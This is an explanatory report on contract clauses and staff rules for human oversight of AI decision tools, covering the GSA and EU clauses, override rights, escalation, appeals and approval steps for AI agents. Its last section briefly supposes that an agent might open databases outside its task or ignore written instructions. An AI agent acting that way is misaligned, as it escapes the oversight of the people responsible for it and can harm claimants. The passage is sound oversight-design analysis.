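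The objection was fair, because a blanket restriction would have made careful review by a contractor a breach of contract, even though the restriction makes sense for a cloud engineer who has no need to read benefit claims. According to FedScoop, the final clause allows hosting, support, security and maintenance providers to use government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. If an agency wants the vendor's staff to review outputs, it should make that review part of the contracted work, so that the access is plainly necessary. The benefits agency avoids the problem as long as its reviewers are its own employees.

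The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement also objected to the logging duty, fearing that every contractor employee would have to log each use of an AI tool, which it called "operationally unworkable at scale". GSA largely addressed this concern by changing the clause's scope. The clause no longer applies when a contractor uses a language model only in internal systems that the government neither buys nor has access to, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

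When Deloitte Australia delivered a report with invented references, the client had bought advice, and AI was a tool Deloitte used to prepare it. GSA's clause would probably not help an American agency in the same position, which would have to rely on the rest of its contract.

Companies that build products on someone else's model also complained that they could not make OpenAI or Google reveal intermediate steps that those developers keep private. The final wording, which refers to recorded steps and commercially reasonable means, appears to give them much of what they wanted. They are still responsible for meeting the clause even when they do not control the underlying model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). This helps the buyer, because it can hold one company to the contract and that company has a reason to choose a model whose developer cooperates.

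The software industry had less success opposing government testing. BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) objected that agencies could run tests as often as they liked, with benchmarks they did not have to disclose. BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said that many vendors lacked the tools to let customers run automated tests. It wanted GSA to drop the provision and use widely accepted benchmarks, or at least to give notice of tests and limit their frequency.

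A limit on how often agencies can test would do little harm, since nobody needs to test a benefits tool every hour. Disclosing the benchmarks could do more harm, because a vendor that knows the test questions can prepare its system for them. The final clause still allows agencies to test for something as vague as "unsolicited ideological content", and BSA has a stronger case there, because a vendor can't design for a standard that nobody will describe. For accuracy on payslips, the standard is obvious and only the test cases need to stay secret.

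### How GSA responded, and where the text is

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency was integrating feedback to clarify obligations and "improve commercial workability". GSA did not plan to publish a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, Koses (2026) instead encourages people to compare the versions with AI tools.

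The September update to the same memorandum, RGO-2026-01, contains the official final text. The clause is in part 552, and the instructions for when contracting officers should use it are in part 539. The clause is a "class deviation", a change to GSA's purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking and lasts until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations. The rulemaking will include a public comment period, so the oversight sentence could change again.

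New GSA solicitations have had to include the clause since 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, had asked for a phased timetable. GSA made the clause compulsory three weeks after issuing the text, but companies on its main schedule of contracts were to get it through a later update. GSA had scheduled that update for 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

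Most stakeholders reacted with relief, but few commented on oversight. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, who saw "a significant improvement from prior draft versions". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, thought parts of the text could still keep firms out of the public sector market.

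GSA's March draft counted logs and metadata among the "data outputs" that the government owns, but Mondaq reports that the final definition excludes them. The clause separately defines records that reveal how the government works, and that definition might still cover some logs. An agency that wants to keep a record of its reviewers' decisions should say in the order that it owns that record and can export it.

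The clause also overrides any vendor policy that conflicts with it. The March draft gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred a system from refusing work because of the vendor's discretionary policies. A vendor that required human review of high-stakes decisions could hardly have enforced that requirement through its model. Wiley's earlier alert, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, notes that the June draft narrowed the licence to the purpose and scope of the particular contract. A vendor's rule on human review now seems compatible with the clause, which itself calls for means of oversight, though neither side has tested this in court.

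### Australia's two situations

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model AI clauses for federal buyers, with separate provisions for suppliers that use AI while providing a service and for buyers that are acquiring an AI system. This distinction is the clauses' most useful feature, and the EU and GSA texts do not draw it as clearly. When a supplier uses AI to provide a service, as in the Deloitte case, the buyer needs to know that AI is involved and that a person at the supplier has checked the work. When the buyer is acquiring an AI system, the supplier's task is to deliver one that the buyer's own staff can oversee.

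The benefits agency could need both kinds of clause in one year if it buys the claims tool as a system and then hires consultants to evaluate it. If the consultants use a language model to summarize 500 case files and nobody checks the summaries, the agency may rely on another unreviewed output to conclude that its reviewers are doing well.

### The case against model clauses

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, has criticised the EU model clauses since their earlier drafts. He mainly objects that they turn the Act's general requirements into contract terms without making them more specific. The annexes leave the substance to the parties, and the vendor usually knows far more about the technology than the public body. In practice, he argues, the vendor ends up setting the standard it must meet. He also doubts more generally that procurement can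 substitute for regulation, because purchasing teams would have to act as AI regulators without the necessary skills or independence.

The 2025 text supports him on human oversight. Article 7 adds almost nothing to Article 14, and the only part that could add something, Annex F, is blank and optional. A small municipality will probably ask its vendor to fill in the annex, and the vendor will describe the product it already sells. The municipality then has a contractual right only to the vendor's existing interface.

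The clauses can be defended because most buyers would have weaker rights without them. A municipality that doesn't use them is likely to sign the vendor's terms, which give it no right to interview the vendor's staff, see the logs or publish what an auditor finds. The Act doesn't give buyers those rights either. It relies mainly on public authorities for enforcement, and an authority with thousands of systems to supervise may never look at a particular benefits tool. Common wording also means that buyers don't each have to negotiate alone, and a vendor that has accepted the clauses in one country will find it harder to call them impossible in another.

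Both sides can be right, because the audit and logging articles need only the small repairs above, while the oversight article depends on what the parties add to it. Much of Sanchez-Graells's objection would no longer apply if buyers published their completed annexes. A municipality could then start from what another city had obtained for the same type of tool. The Commission's buyers' network, which hosts the model clauses, would be an obvious place to collect the annexes.

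### Filling in Annex F for the benefits agency

The agency could organise its annex by the five abilities in Article 7 and give each measure a test that its own staff can run before they accept the system.

| Ability | What the vendor must provide | How the agency checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | A warning on any claim that contains something the tool is known to handle badly, such as a handwritten payslip | Submit 20 such claims and count the warnings |
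| Remain aware of automation bias | A "confirm" button that stays inactive until the reviewer has opened the evidence behind a recommended refusal | Try to confirm a refusal without opening anything |
| Interpret the output | The income figure used, the document it came from and the rule applied, each with a link | Ask reviewers to trace ten refusals to their sources without the vendor's help |
| Override | A way to change any recommendation on the same screen, and no refusal letter until a reviewer has decided | Leave five claims unopened overnight and look for letters |
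| Intervene or stop | A control with which a named manager can halt new recommendations and send the claims to staff | Use it during the trial and count the claims before and after |

The second measure is the weakest. Reviewers under pressure will learn to open the payslip and close it again, and the log will record that they opened it, so the agency should not let the vendor describe the measure as proof that people read the evidence. The measure would still stop reviewers from approving a decision without opening the evidence at all, and it would be cheap to build.

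A sixth entry should require the vendor to log the recommendation, the version of the tool, the documents opened, the reviewer's decision and the times for each claim, and to let the agency export these records without charge. Recording the version matters because an update can make the tool worse at something reviewers have stopped checking. GSA's clause gives contractors seven days to report a change that materially degrades performance, and the agency could ask for the same.

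Annex F lists measures that the supplier takes, so it has no place for the agency's own promises. If the agency commits in the contract to ten minutes of review per claim and falls short in a busy month, the vendor can blame the shortfall for every wrong refusal. But if the contract sets no pace, the vendor can design a screen that works only for someone with half an hour per claim. The agency could instead state the pace as a design assumption, for example that a reviewer will handle up to 45 claims a day, and require the vendor to show during the trial that its screen is usable at that speed. Any promise about staffing would go in the agency's own published policy, where claimants could see it.

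The tender documents have to include all this. Under Article 21 of the model clauses, the supplier can't charge extra for work that the clauses require unless the parties agree otherwise, so bidders will include the cost of the annex in their price. Procurement law may limit how far the agency can change the annex after choosing a supplier.

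## Override rights and what makes them usable

The agency's contract can require a button that changes a recommended refusal, but the reviewers may still be unable to use it. When a vendor or a buyer says that a reviewer "can override" an output, they may mean any of four things:

- the software allows it
- the job description permits it
- the reviewer has the information and time to do it
- the reviewer suffers no penalty for it

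Any one of these four conditions can be missing while the other three are met. A vendor who answers "reviewers can override all outputs" in a tender usually means only that the software allows it.

### How each one goes missing

Software is the easiest to test, but it can fail in small ways. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a manager who gets an automated alert that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but has never received instructions on how to change anything in the system. Software can also offer too few choices. If the benefits tool's screen has only "approve" and "refuse" buttons, a reviewer who finds that a claimant is due a reduced amount cannot enter the correct decision.

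Managers may forbid reviewers to use a working override button, as some did in Poland's job centres. A milder restriction is to require a supervisor's approval for every override, so that a reviewer who spots a misread payslip can only ask for a change. In a public agency, reviewers also need the legal power to make the decision. If the agency has not delegated to a reviewer the power to award a benefit, the reviewer cannot validly award one, even if the software allows it.

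The authority to override a system is of little use without information. The European Data Protection Supervisor's staff cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots were supposed to take over when an automatic stabiliser control went wrong. The pilots had a very strong reason to override it, but they had poor training and little insight into how it worked, and they hesitated or struggled to do so in emergencies. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Office reviewers usually need more ordinary information. In the Dutch draft's examples, a warehouse worker flagged for clocking in late had been at the dentist, and a misplaced comma made a payment look like fraud. A reviewer who sees only a risk score can't discover either fact.

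A reviewer who has everything else needed to override a tool may still not do so if overriding brings a penalty. According to the Supervisor's staff, the employees who processed Australia's Robodebt notices had the theoretical power and understanding to override them, but management wanted volume. The penalty may be no more than a missed target or an awkward meeting. It also tends to fall on reviewers who overrule a correct recommendation, because those who follow a wrong one can blame the tool.

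The Supervisor's staff give a similar list of conditions, taken from research by Sterz and colleagues, but its last item is that the reviewer should have "fitting intentions". A buyer can do little about intentions directly, but it can remove the targets and punishments that discourage well-meaning reviewers from acting on them.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority gives reviewers permission to override the system, and competence and training give them part of the knowledge they need to do so. The Act does not define "support", which could include time, technical help and a manager who backs justified overrides. Article 26(2) also does not expressly forbid employers from penalising reviewers for overriding the system.

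The next paragraph on the European Commission's *Article 26* page leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. An agency that allowed ninety seconds per claim could cite that freedom. Its critics could reply that this does not allow it to withhold support that the article calls necessary. The courts are unlikely to settle this soon, because the duty does not apply to benefits tools until December 2027.

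Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The EU or a member state can lift this requirement by law for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers two checks disproportionate. That exception could cover many of the authorities most likely to use these systems.

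Under this rule, one doubtful person can block the machine's output, and accepting it takes twice the work. Most review screens make the output easier to accept than to block. The benefits agency could apply the rule by requiring two reviewers to confirm each refusal. If the tool recommended refusing 600 of the day's 1,800 claims, this would add as many as 600 reviews a day, so the agency might require a second review only for refusals that stop someone's whole income. The Supervisor's staff also recommend a second check for critical decisions, the "four-eyes" principle, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first one's answer. Even then, two people looking at the same misleading screen may make the same mistake.

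### Protection for staff who override

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, comes closest to covering all four meanings. It applies to companies that organise work through apps, such as Uber and Deliveroo. Article 10(2) requires these companies to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee the effects of automated decisions on workers. The people who do this must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including authority to override decisions. They must also be protected from "dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they do this work. The words "other adverse treatment" matter because an employer can punish someone with worse shifts or a poor appraisal without starting a disciplinary case.

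Article 10(5) adds that a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exceptions for contracts or consent. A platform that blocked drivers automatically, as the Dutch regulator found Uber had done, would break this rule even if it reviewed every block afterwards.

The protection covers people whose function is "oversight and evaluation", which may not include an employee who only decides individual suspensions. If platform workers lose their work after asserting their rights, the directive makes the company prove that it had another reason. That rule does not mention reviewers, so a reviewer dismissed after a series of overrides might have to prove that the overrides were the reason, unless national law provides otherwise. Fines can reach the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover,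 whichever is higher.

Private companies generally have no duties under a directive until a member state writes it into national law, and most states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on a count by EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. In late November, Human Rights Watch (2026) had counted the same states except Lithuania, and found that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft.

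Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that, according to a European Commission spokesperson, most states had not yet notified the Commission of national measures. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged them to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*. The Commission can take states that delay to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. For now, a reviewer at a German delivery platform who reverses a suspension has to rely on ordinary employment law.

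The benefits agency is not a platform, so the directive would not protect its reviewers in any country. The agency could still add the same protection to its staff rules. This would restrict the agency very little unless its managers intended to punish reviewers for overrides.

### Design choices that favour agreement

Some review screens ask for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the tool. If confirming takes one click but overriding takes two minutes of typing, a reviewer who is allowed ninety seconds per claim can't override the tool in time. Reasons for overrides help the agency find faults in the tool, but the agency should also have its own reason for refusing someone a benefit. It could ask for a short reason for every refusal, whether or not the tool recommended it, and let reviewers choose common reasons from a list.

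A pre-ticked "confirm" box has a similar effect, because pressing Enter records agreement. The vendor can easily leave both choices blank. A more demanding option is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a view. The Dutch authority's draft suggests letting reviewers make several decisions before they see the algorithm's output, then comparing the two to test whether reviewers have enough room for their own judgement. Doing this for every claim would use up much of the time the tool saves, but the agency could do it for a few claims a day.

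Approving the tool's recommendations automatically after a time limit, as happens with the refusals that go out at five o'clock, also favours those recommendations. The agency could avoid this by holding every unopened claim, but its staff shortage would then delay claimants who were about to be paid. It would be fairer to hold only the unopened refusals and let straightforward full payments go out, subject to the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

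Targets for agreement with the tool are the crudest of these choices. Few managers would write one down, but they can appear under other names. A "quality score" that counts every departure from the recommendation as an error is an agreement target, and so is a ranking of the reviewers with the most overrides. The vendor's contract may contain one too, if the vendor earns a bonus when staff accept a certain share of the tool's recommendations. A minimum number of overrides would be no better, because reviewers who were about to miss the minimum would start changing correct decisions.

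### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office developed Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that searches case records and recommends what immigration action its officials should consider next. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the training materials after a year of freedom of information requests.

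Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that the design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations. They must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials with heavy targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping recommendations.

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's side of a dispute over a freedom of information request. The department said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject those they consider inappropriate, and that there are no targets for acceptance or rejection. Staff who accept a recommendation still have to enter the action in the main casework systems before it happens. The department checks a random sample of the tool's data and rules each year. The ICO accepted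 the department's explanation, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of some documents and did not rule on whether the reviews met data protection law.

The two sides also disagree about what IPIC is used for. The Home Office says IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or what bail conditions to set. Privacy International says the training materials refer to recommendations on bail conditions, deportations and cases under the scheme for EU citizens living in the UK. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell who is right.

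Both accounts of the review step could be true. Having no target for agreement rules out one bad design choice, but it does not address the complaint that only a rejection needs an explanation. If officials have to clear a certain number of cases, they will be tempted to accept because it is quicker, even though nobody has told them to. Having to enter the action separately could be a useful second check if officials think again at that point, but they might just copy the recommendation. Privacy International's evidence concerns the tool's design, so it shows that officials have a reason to accept too readily, but not how often they do.

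In August 2025 the group took its objections to the ICO in *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, which also covers a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring. The ICO does not appear to have announced an outcome.

The Home Office built IPIC itself, so it could change the tool to ask for reasons whether a user accepts or rejects a recommendation. A buyer using a vendor's product may have to pay for the same change unless the contract already requires it.

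### When overrides make results worse

Reviewers can also override too often. The Dutch authority's draft describes "algorithmic aversion", the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is known to be more accurate than people. The Supervisor's staff quote Crootof and colleagues' warning that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", with human bias undermining the machine's consistency.

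When each claim has only two possible results, overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of the recommendations that reviewers change were wrong. Suppose the benefits tool is wrong on 90 of the day's 1,800 claims and reviewers change 100 recommendations. If 60 of those 100 were wrong, the reviewers correct 60 errors and introduce 40, which leaves 70 errors. If only 20 were wrong, the override rate is the same, but the reviewers correct 20 errors and introduce 80, which raises the total to 150.

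A wrong refusal can do more harm than a wrong approval. It may leave someone unable to pay the rent, whereas the agency can sometimes recover an overpayment. The agency might therefore accept a few more wrong approvals to prevent wrong refusals, but it should decide that openly rather than leave each reviewer to set their own standard.

Bias is a more serious problem because it disadvantages particular people. Reviewers might give the benefit of the doubt to claimants who write fluent letters and hold others to the tool's recommendation. Each override might look reasonable by itself, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared groups of claimants.

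### Limiting discretion without removing it

The Dutch draft says that reviewers' discretion "does not have to be unbounded". For example, it notes that data protection law limits what extra information they may collect, and that asking a person for more can be a burden. At the benefits agency, the first limit is eligibility law, since a reviewer cannot use an override to award a benefit to someone who isn't entitled to it.

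The agency could ask reviewers to choose one of four grounds for an override:

- the tool used a wrong fact or missed one
- it applied the wrong rule
- it failed to consider a relevant circumstance
- there is some other reason, which the reviewer explains

The open category is essential because nobody can list every unusual case in advance. UK public law also generally forbids authorities from applying a policy so rigidly that officials cannot consider exceptions.

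The agency could set different conditions depending on whom the override would hurt. A single reviewer could change a recommended refusal to an approval, but changing a recommended approval to a refusal would need a second reviewer, since the claimant would otherwise lose money because one person disagreed with the tool. Senior staff could later check a random sample of decisions. The sample should include agreements as well as overrides, or reviewers will learn to avoid scrutiny by agreeing with the tool.

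Requiring a supervisor to approve every override in advance is too restrictive. A cap on the number of overrides is worse, because a reviewer who reached it would have to confirm refusals they believed were wrong. The contract should bar the vendor from building either limit into the product, and let the agency edit the list of grounds for an override without paying for a new version.

### The elements of an override clause

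The vendor can deliver only some of what a reviewer needs, so the agency has to put some terms in the vendor's contract and the rest in its own staff rules.

| Element | Term for the benefits agency | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Who may override | Any reviewer who has completed the training and has delegated power to decide claims | Staff rules, with matching account permissions in the contract |
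| Which outputs | Every recommendation, and the figures and summaries behind it | Contract |
| Until when | Until the agency notifies the claimant, with equal time to change an agreement or an override | Contract |
| What record | The log required by Annex F, with a short reason for every refusal and every override | Contract |
| What protection | No dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for an override in good faith | Staff rules, and the contract if the vendor supplies the reviewers |
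| Use for retraining | None without the agency's written permission | Contract |

The right to correct the figures behind a recommendation is easy to overlook. If the tool misreads a monthly income of £1,200 as £12,000, a reviewer who can change only the final result will approve the claim but leave the wrong income on file. That error could cause another refusal at renewal.

Protection for reviewers who act in good faith should cover honest mistakes, including those that cost the agency money, but not taking a bribe or approving a friend's claim. Managers can still deal with persistent carelessness, provided they treat careless agreement with the AI system as seriously as careless overrides. If the vendor employs the reviewers, the agency can't protect them through its own staff rules, so the contract should require the vendor to give them the same protection and to tell the agency before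 removing a reviewer from the work.

The two companies are most likely to disagree about retraining. A vendor will want the overrides because they show where its tool went wrong, and the agency may benefit from a better tool. But retraining would also build the reviewers' mistakes and prejudices into the tool. Recommendations that reviewers accepted without reading the claim are a bigger danger. Suppose the tool wrongly recommends refusing 50 claims with handwritten payslips, and reviewers notice ten of the errors. If the vendor treats all 50 final decisions as correct answers, 40 of those training examples will be wrong.

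A vendor that uses claimants' personal data to improve a product for other customers is no longer acting only on the agency's instructions, and will generally have its own responsibilities for that use under data protection law. The agency would also need a lawful basis for sharing the data.

The agency could allow retraining on cases that a second person has checked, after removing details that identify claimants. It should say whether the vendor may use the improvements in its product for other customers, and ask for a lower price if so. The contract should also require the vendor to test each retrained version on the agency's own cases before reviewers use it, and to keep the old version available.

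## Escalation, suspension and appeal

A reviewer who overrides a recommendation settles one claim, but some problems have to go to someone else, and each kind needs its own procedure. A claim may be too hard for the reviewer to decide, the tool may be making the same mistake in hundreds of files, or a claimant may dispute a refusal that the agency has already sent.

The benefits agency might set up its routes like this:

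| | Hard case | Suspected fault | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The reviewer cannot settle the claim from the file | Three similar errors in a day, or one that could affect many claimants | The claimant says the decision is wrong, in any form |
| Recipient | A senior caseworker with power to decide claims | The duty manager, who can stop the tool, and the vendor | An officer who had no part in the first decision |
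| Time limit | Two working days | Two hours for the manager to decide, four for the vendor to start investigating | Two weeks |
| Pending cases | No letter goes out, and existing payments continue | Refusals that the fault may have affected wait for a decision by hand | Existing payments continue where the law allows |
| Record | The question, the answer and the reasons | The tool's version, the cases, and the manager's decision, even if it was to carry on | New evidence, the result, and whether the tool contributed to the error |

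### Hard cases

Without written rules on when to refer a claim, a nervous reviewer will refer every claim with a missing page, while a confident one will refer none. For example, the agency could tell reviewers to refer a claim when two documents give different incomes, or when they doubt a refusal that would cut off someone's entire income.

Workload targets can discourage referrals. If a referred claim doesn't count towards a reviewer's 300 a day, guessing is quicker than referring it, so the agency should count referred claims. It also needs enough senior staff to handle them. If reviewers referred 2% of claims, or 36 a day, and each referral took 25 minutes, they would occupy two senior caseworkers full-time.

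A claim still undecided after two days should go to the senior caseworker's manager. If the tool's recommendation took effect instead, the hardest claims would get the least human attention. The manager's answer should also go to the other five reviewers, who will probably face the same question.

### Suspected faults

Six reviewers could each see one misread payslip and assume it was an isolated error. The agency therefore needs a shared list where reviewers can record suspected faults, even if they don't know the cause.

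The report should go to the duty manager and the vendor at the same time. The vendor can find the cause, but it has a commercial reason to keep the tool running. The manager can stop the tool in minutes without knowing why it failed, and the contract should let her do so without the vendor's consent. The contract should also class repeated wrong refusals as urgent, because support terms often reserve the fastest response for outages, and a tool can wrongly refuse claims without going down.

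The manager also has to deal with decisions already sent out. Suppose the fault came with an update 15 working days ago and affects the roughly 90 claims a day that include handwritten payslips. The agency then has about 1,350 decisions to check, and it can find them only if it logged which version of the tool handled each claim.

The AI Act makes part of this route compulsory. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It must also inform the vendor or distributor, and the public authority that enforces the Act, "without undue delay". If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must inform the vendor immediately and then the authority. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination by a tool against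 disabled claimants could qualify even if nobody was physically injured.

"Reason to consider" is a low threshold, since the agency need not prove the fault first. "Risk" is harder to establish because the Act takes the term from product-safety law, where it means potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. One misread payslip would not qualify, but a long run of wrong refusals might. The paragraph also refers to the vendor's instructions. If those assume ten minutes per claim and reviewers get ninety seconds, the agency could argue that its own haste caused the harm and that the paragraph doesn't apply. But it would then be admitting that it broke a separate duty to follow the instructions.

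Article 26(5) sets no rules for claims pending when the tool is switched off, and it does not apply to benefits tools until December 2027. Until then, the agency has to rely on its contract and its own procedures.

OMB already requires US federal agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use of AI that does not meet its minimum practices. An agency would therefore have to turn off even an accurate tool if it had never trained the operators. It must also have a plan for discontinuing a high-impact system that is not performing "at an appropriate level", and must stop using the system if it cannot adequately reduce the risk. OMB doesn't explain "safely", but stopping a system suddenly the day before benefit payments are due could do more harm than using it for another day with closer checks.

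According to FedScoop, the GSA clause gives the government a contractual right to suspend use of a language model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension until the vendor had satisfactorily addressed performance issues. The final wording is better for a manager who only suspects a fault, because she doesn't have to argue with the vendor about whether there is one.

Restarting the tool also needs a rule. Before the tool handles new claims, the agency should rerun the claims that went wrong, and someone other than the vendor should confirm the results.

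### Appeals

The person appealing has not seen the reviewer's screen and may not know that the agency used a tool, so the agency should accept a phone call saying "this is wrong" without asking for grounds. If one in twenty of the 600 people refused each day appealed, the agency would get 30 appeals a day. At 45 minutes per appeal, they would occupy three officers.

The reviewing officer should reach a view from the file and any new evidence before looking at the tool's recommendation. Rerunning the tool on the same data would probably repeat the mistake. An existing claimant can keep receiving the benefit during the review, but a new claimant has no payment to continue and may need a provisional one, if benefit law permits it. The refusal letter should also give the deadline for appealing to an outside tribunal, so that claimants don't miss it while waiting for the agency's review.

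Officers should add successful appeals to the list of suspected faults. Five appeals over the same type of payslip may be the first sign of an error that all six reviewers missed.

Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive lets people who work through apps ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can mean changing the system or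 no longer using it.

The words "or supported" mean that human involvement in the decision does not remove the worker's right to a review, whereas it can under data protection law. However, workers generally cannot use Article 11 against a private platform until their member state writes the directive into national law.

Colorado also gives people an appeal when a human made the original decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated technology that "materially influences" decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and insurance. After an adverse outcome, the person can request "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The law requires vendors to supply instructions for this review where applicable.

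Colorado's October draft of the detailed rules presumed that a score had influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the score and the decision matched it. Employers could rebut this presumption, but it would apply to a promotion tool even if the manager had interviewed every candidate, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

The main weakness of the Colorado right is that companies must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) lists the factors in the October draft, including the severity of the harm, the cost of a review and the availability of reviewers. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as food or shelter. Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules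 Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted version requires companies that decline a review to support their decision with specific evidence.

The October draft gave companies 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review, which is a long time to wait for a decision on food or rent. Anyone relying on these limits should check them against the adopted rules. The draft would also have made companies pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected a person's data. External reviewers could qualify if the contract prevented the company from influencing individual results. The same term makes sense for any buyer whose vendor supplies the reviewers.

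The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but people may not be able to rely on it at first because the AI company xAI has challenged it in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted, or until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the law, and that the state's attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after a ruling on that request. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, as the law creates no new right to sue.

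The law probably would not apply to a public benefits agency in Colorado. It lists public benefits among the areas it covers, but Mondaq reports that the state law department believes the law does not apply to state and local governments. The department encourages these governments to comply voluntarily.

### Approval steps for AI agents

An AI agent plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email or a database. If the benefits agency bought one, the agent might read a claim, write to the employer, correct the income figure and stop a payment. A reviewer who saw only the final result could reverse the decision, but could not unsend the letter to the employer. The agency therefore has to decide which steps need approval before the agent takes them.

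The most detailed government guidance on this comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), revised in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a high-risk field
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments
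- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's task
- anything for which the user has chosen to require approval

At the benefits agency, these categories could lead to the following rules:

| What the agent wants to do | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read the claim file or look up a benefit rule | No approval, but the system logs it |
| Send a standard reminder to a claimant | Staff approve the wording once |
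| Write to an employer about a claimant | A reviewer approves each letter |
| Change the income on file | A reviewer compares the new figure with the document |
| Refuse a claim, or reduce or stop a payment | A reviewer decides and writes a short reason |
| Change a claimant's bank details | The agent has no permission to do this |

The last rule is the safest because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. IMDA recommends building such limits into the software, especially for higher-risk actions, because an agent may not follow a written instruction.

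Approving steps separately has its own risk because each step can look routine. A reviewer might let the agent request a document, later let it mark the document as overdue, and finally let it suspend the claim for non-cooperation, without anyone considering whether the claimant should lose the money. IMDA suggests that for complex tasks, people may do better to edit the agent's plan before it starts. At the benefits agency, the reviewer should also see the earlier steps when the agent asks to suspend the claim.

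IMDA also recommends that the system deny an action by default when no approver is available. This works well when the action is deleting a database. For benefits, the agency has to work out what denial would do. If the agent requests approval to stop a payment and nobody answers, the payment continues, which is the safer result. But if the request is to renew a payment that is about to expire, denial means the claimant's payments stop. The agency could have existing payments renew automatically until a person decides.

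Waiting for approval can sometimes be dangerous. OMB gives the example of an AI safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where requiring human approval would not be practicable. The agency could use the same reasoning to let software freeze a suspicious change of bank details at night, provided that someone looked at it first thing in the morning.

### When people approve without reading

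Suppose the agent takes eight steps per claim and asks for approval each time. Six reviewers would receive 14,400 requests a day, which leaves them about 11 seconds for each. They would soon be clicking "approve" out of habit, but the log would still record human approval for every step. If the agent asked only before refusing a claim, they would receive 600 requests a day.

So the most effective answer is to ask users for approval less often. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a type of command can be permanent for a project. This reduces interruptions, but one careless click can authorise that type of command for months. CodeBuddy therefore checks for suspicious variations on approved commands and can ask again. Users can also relax the settings for low-risk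 projects. The case study includes no figures on whether engineers read the remaining requests.

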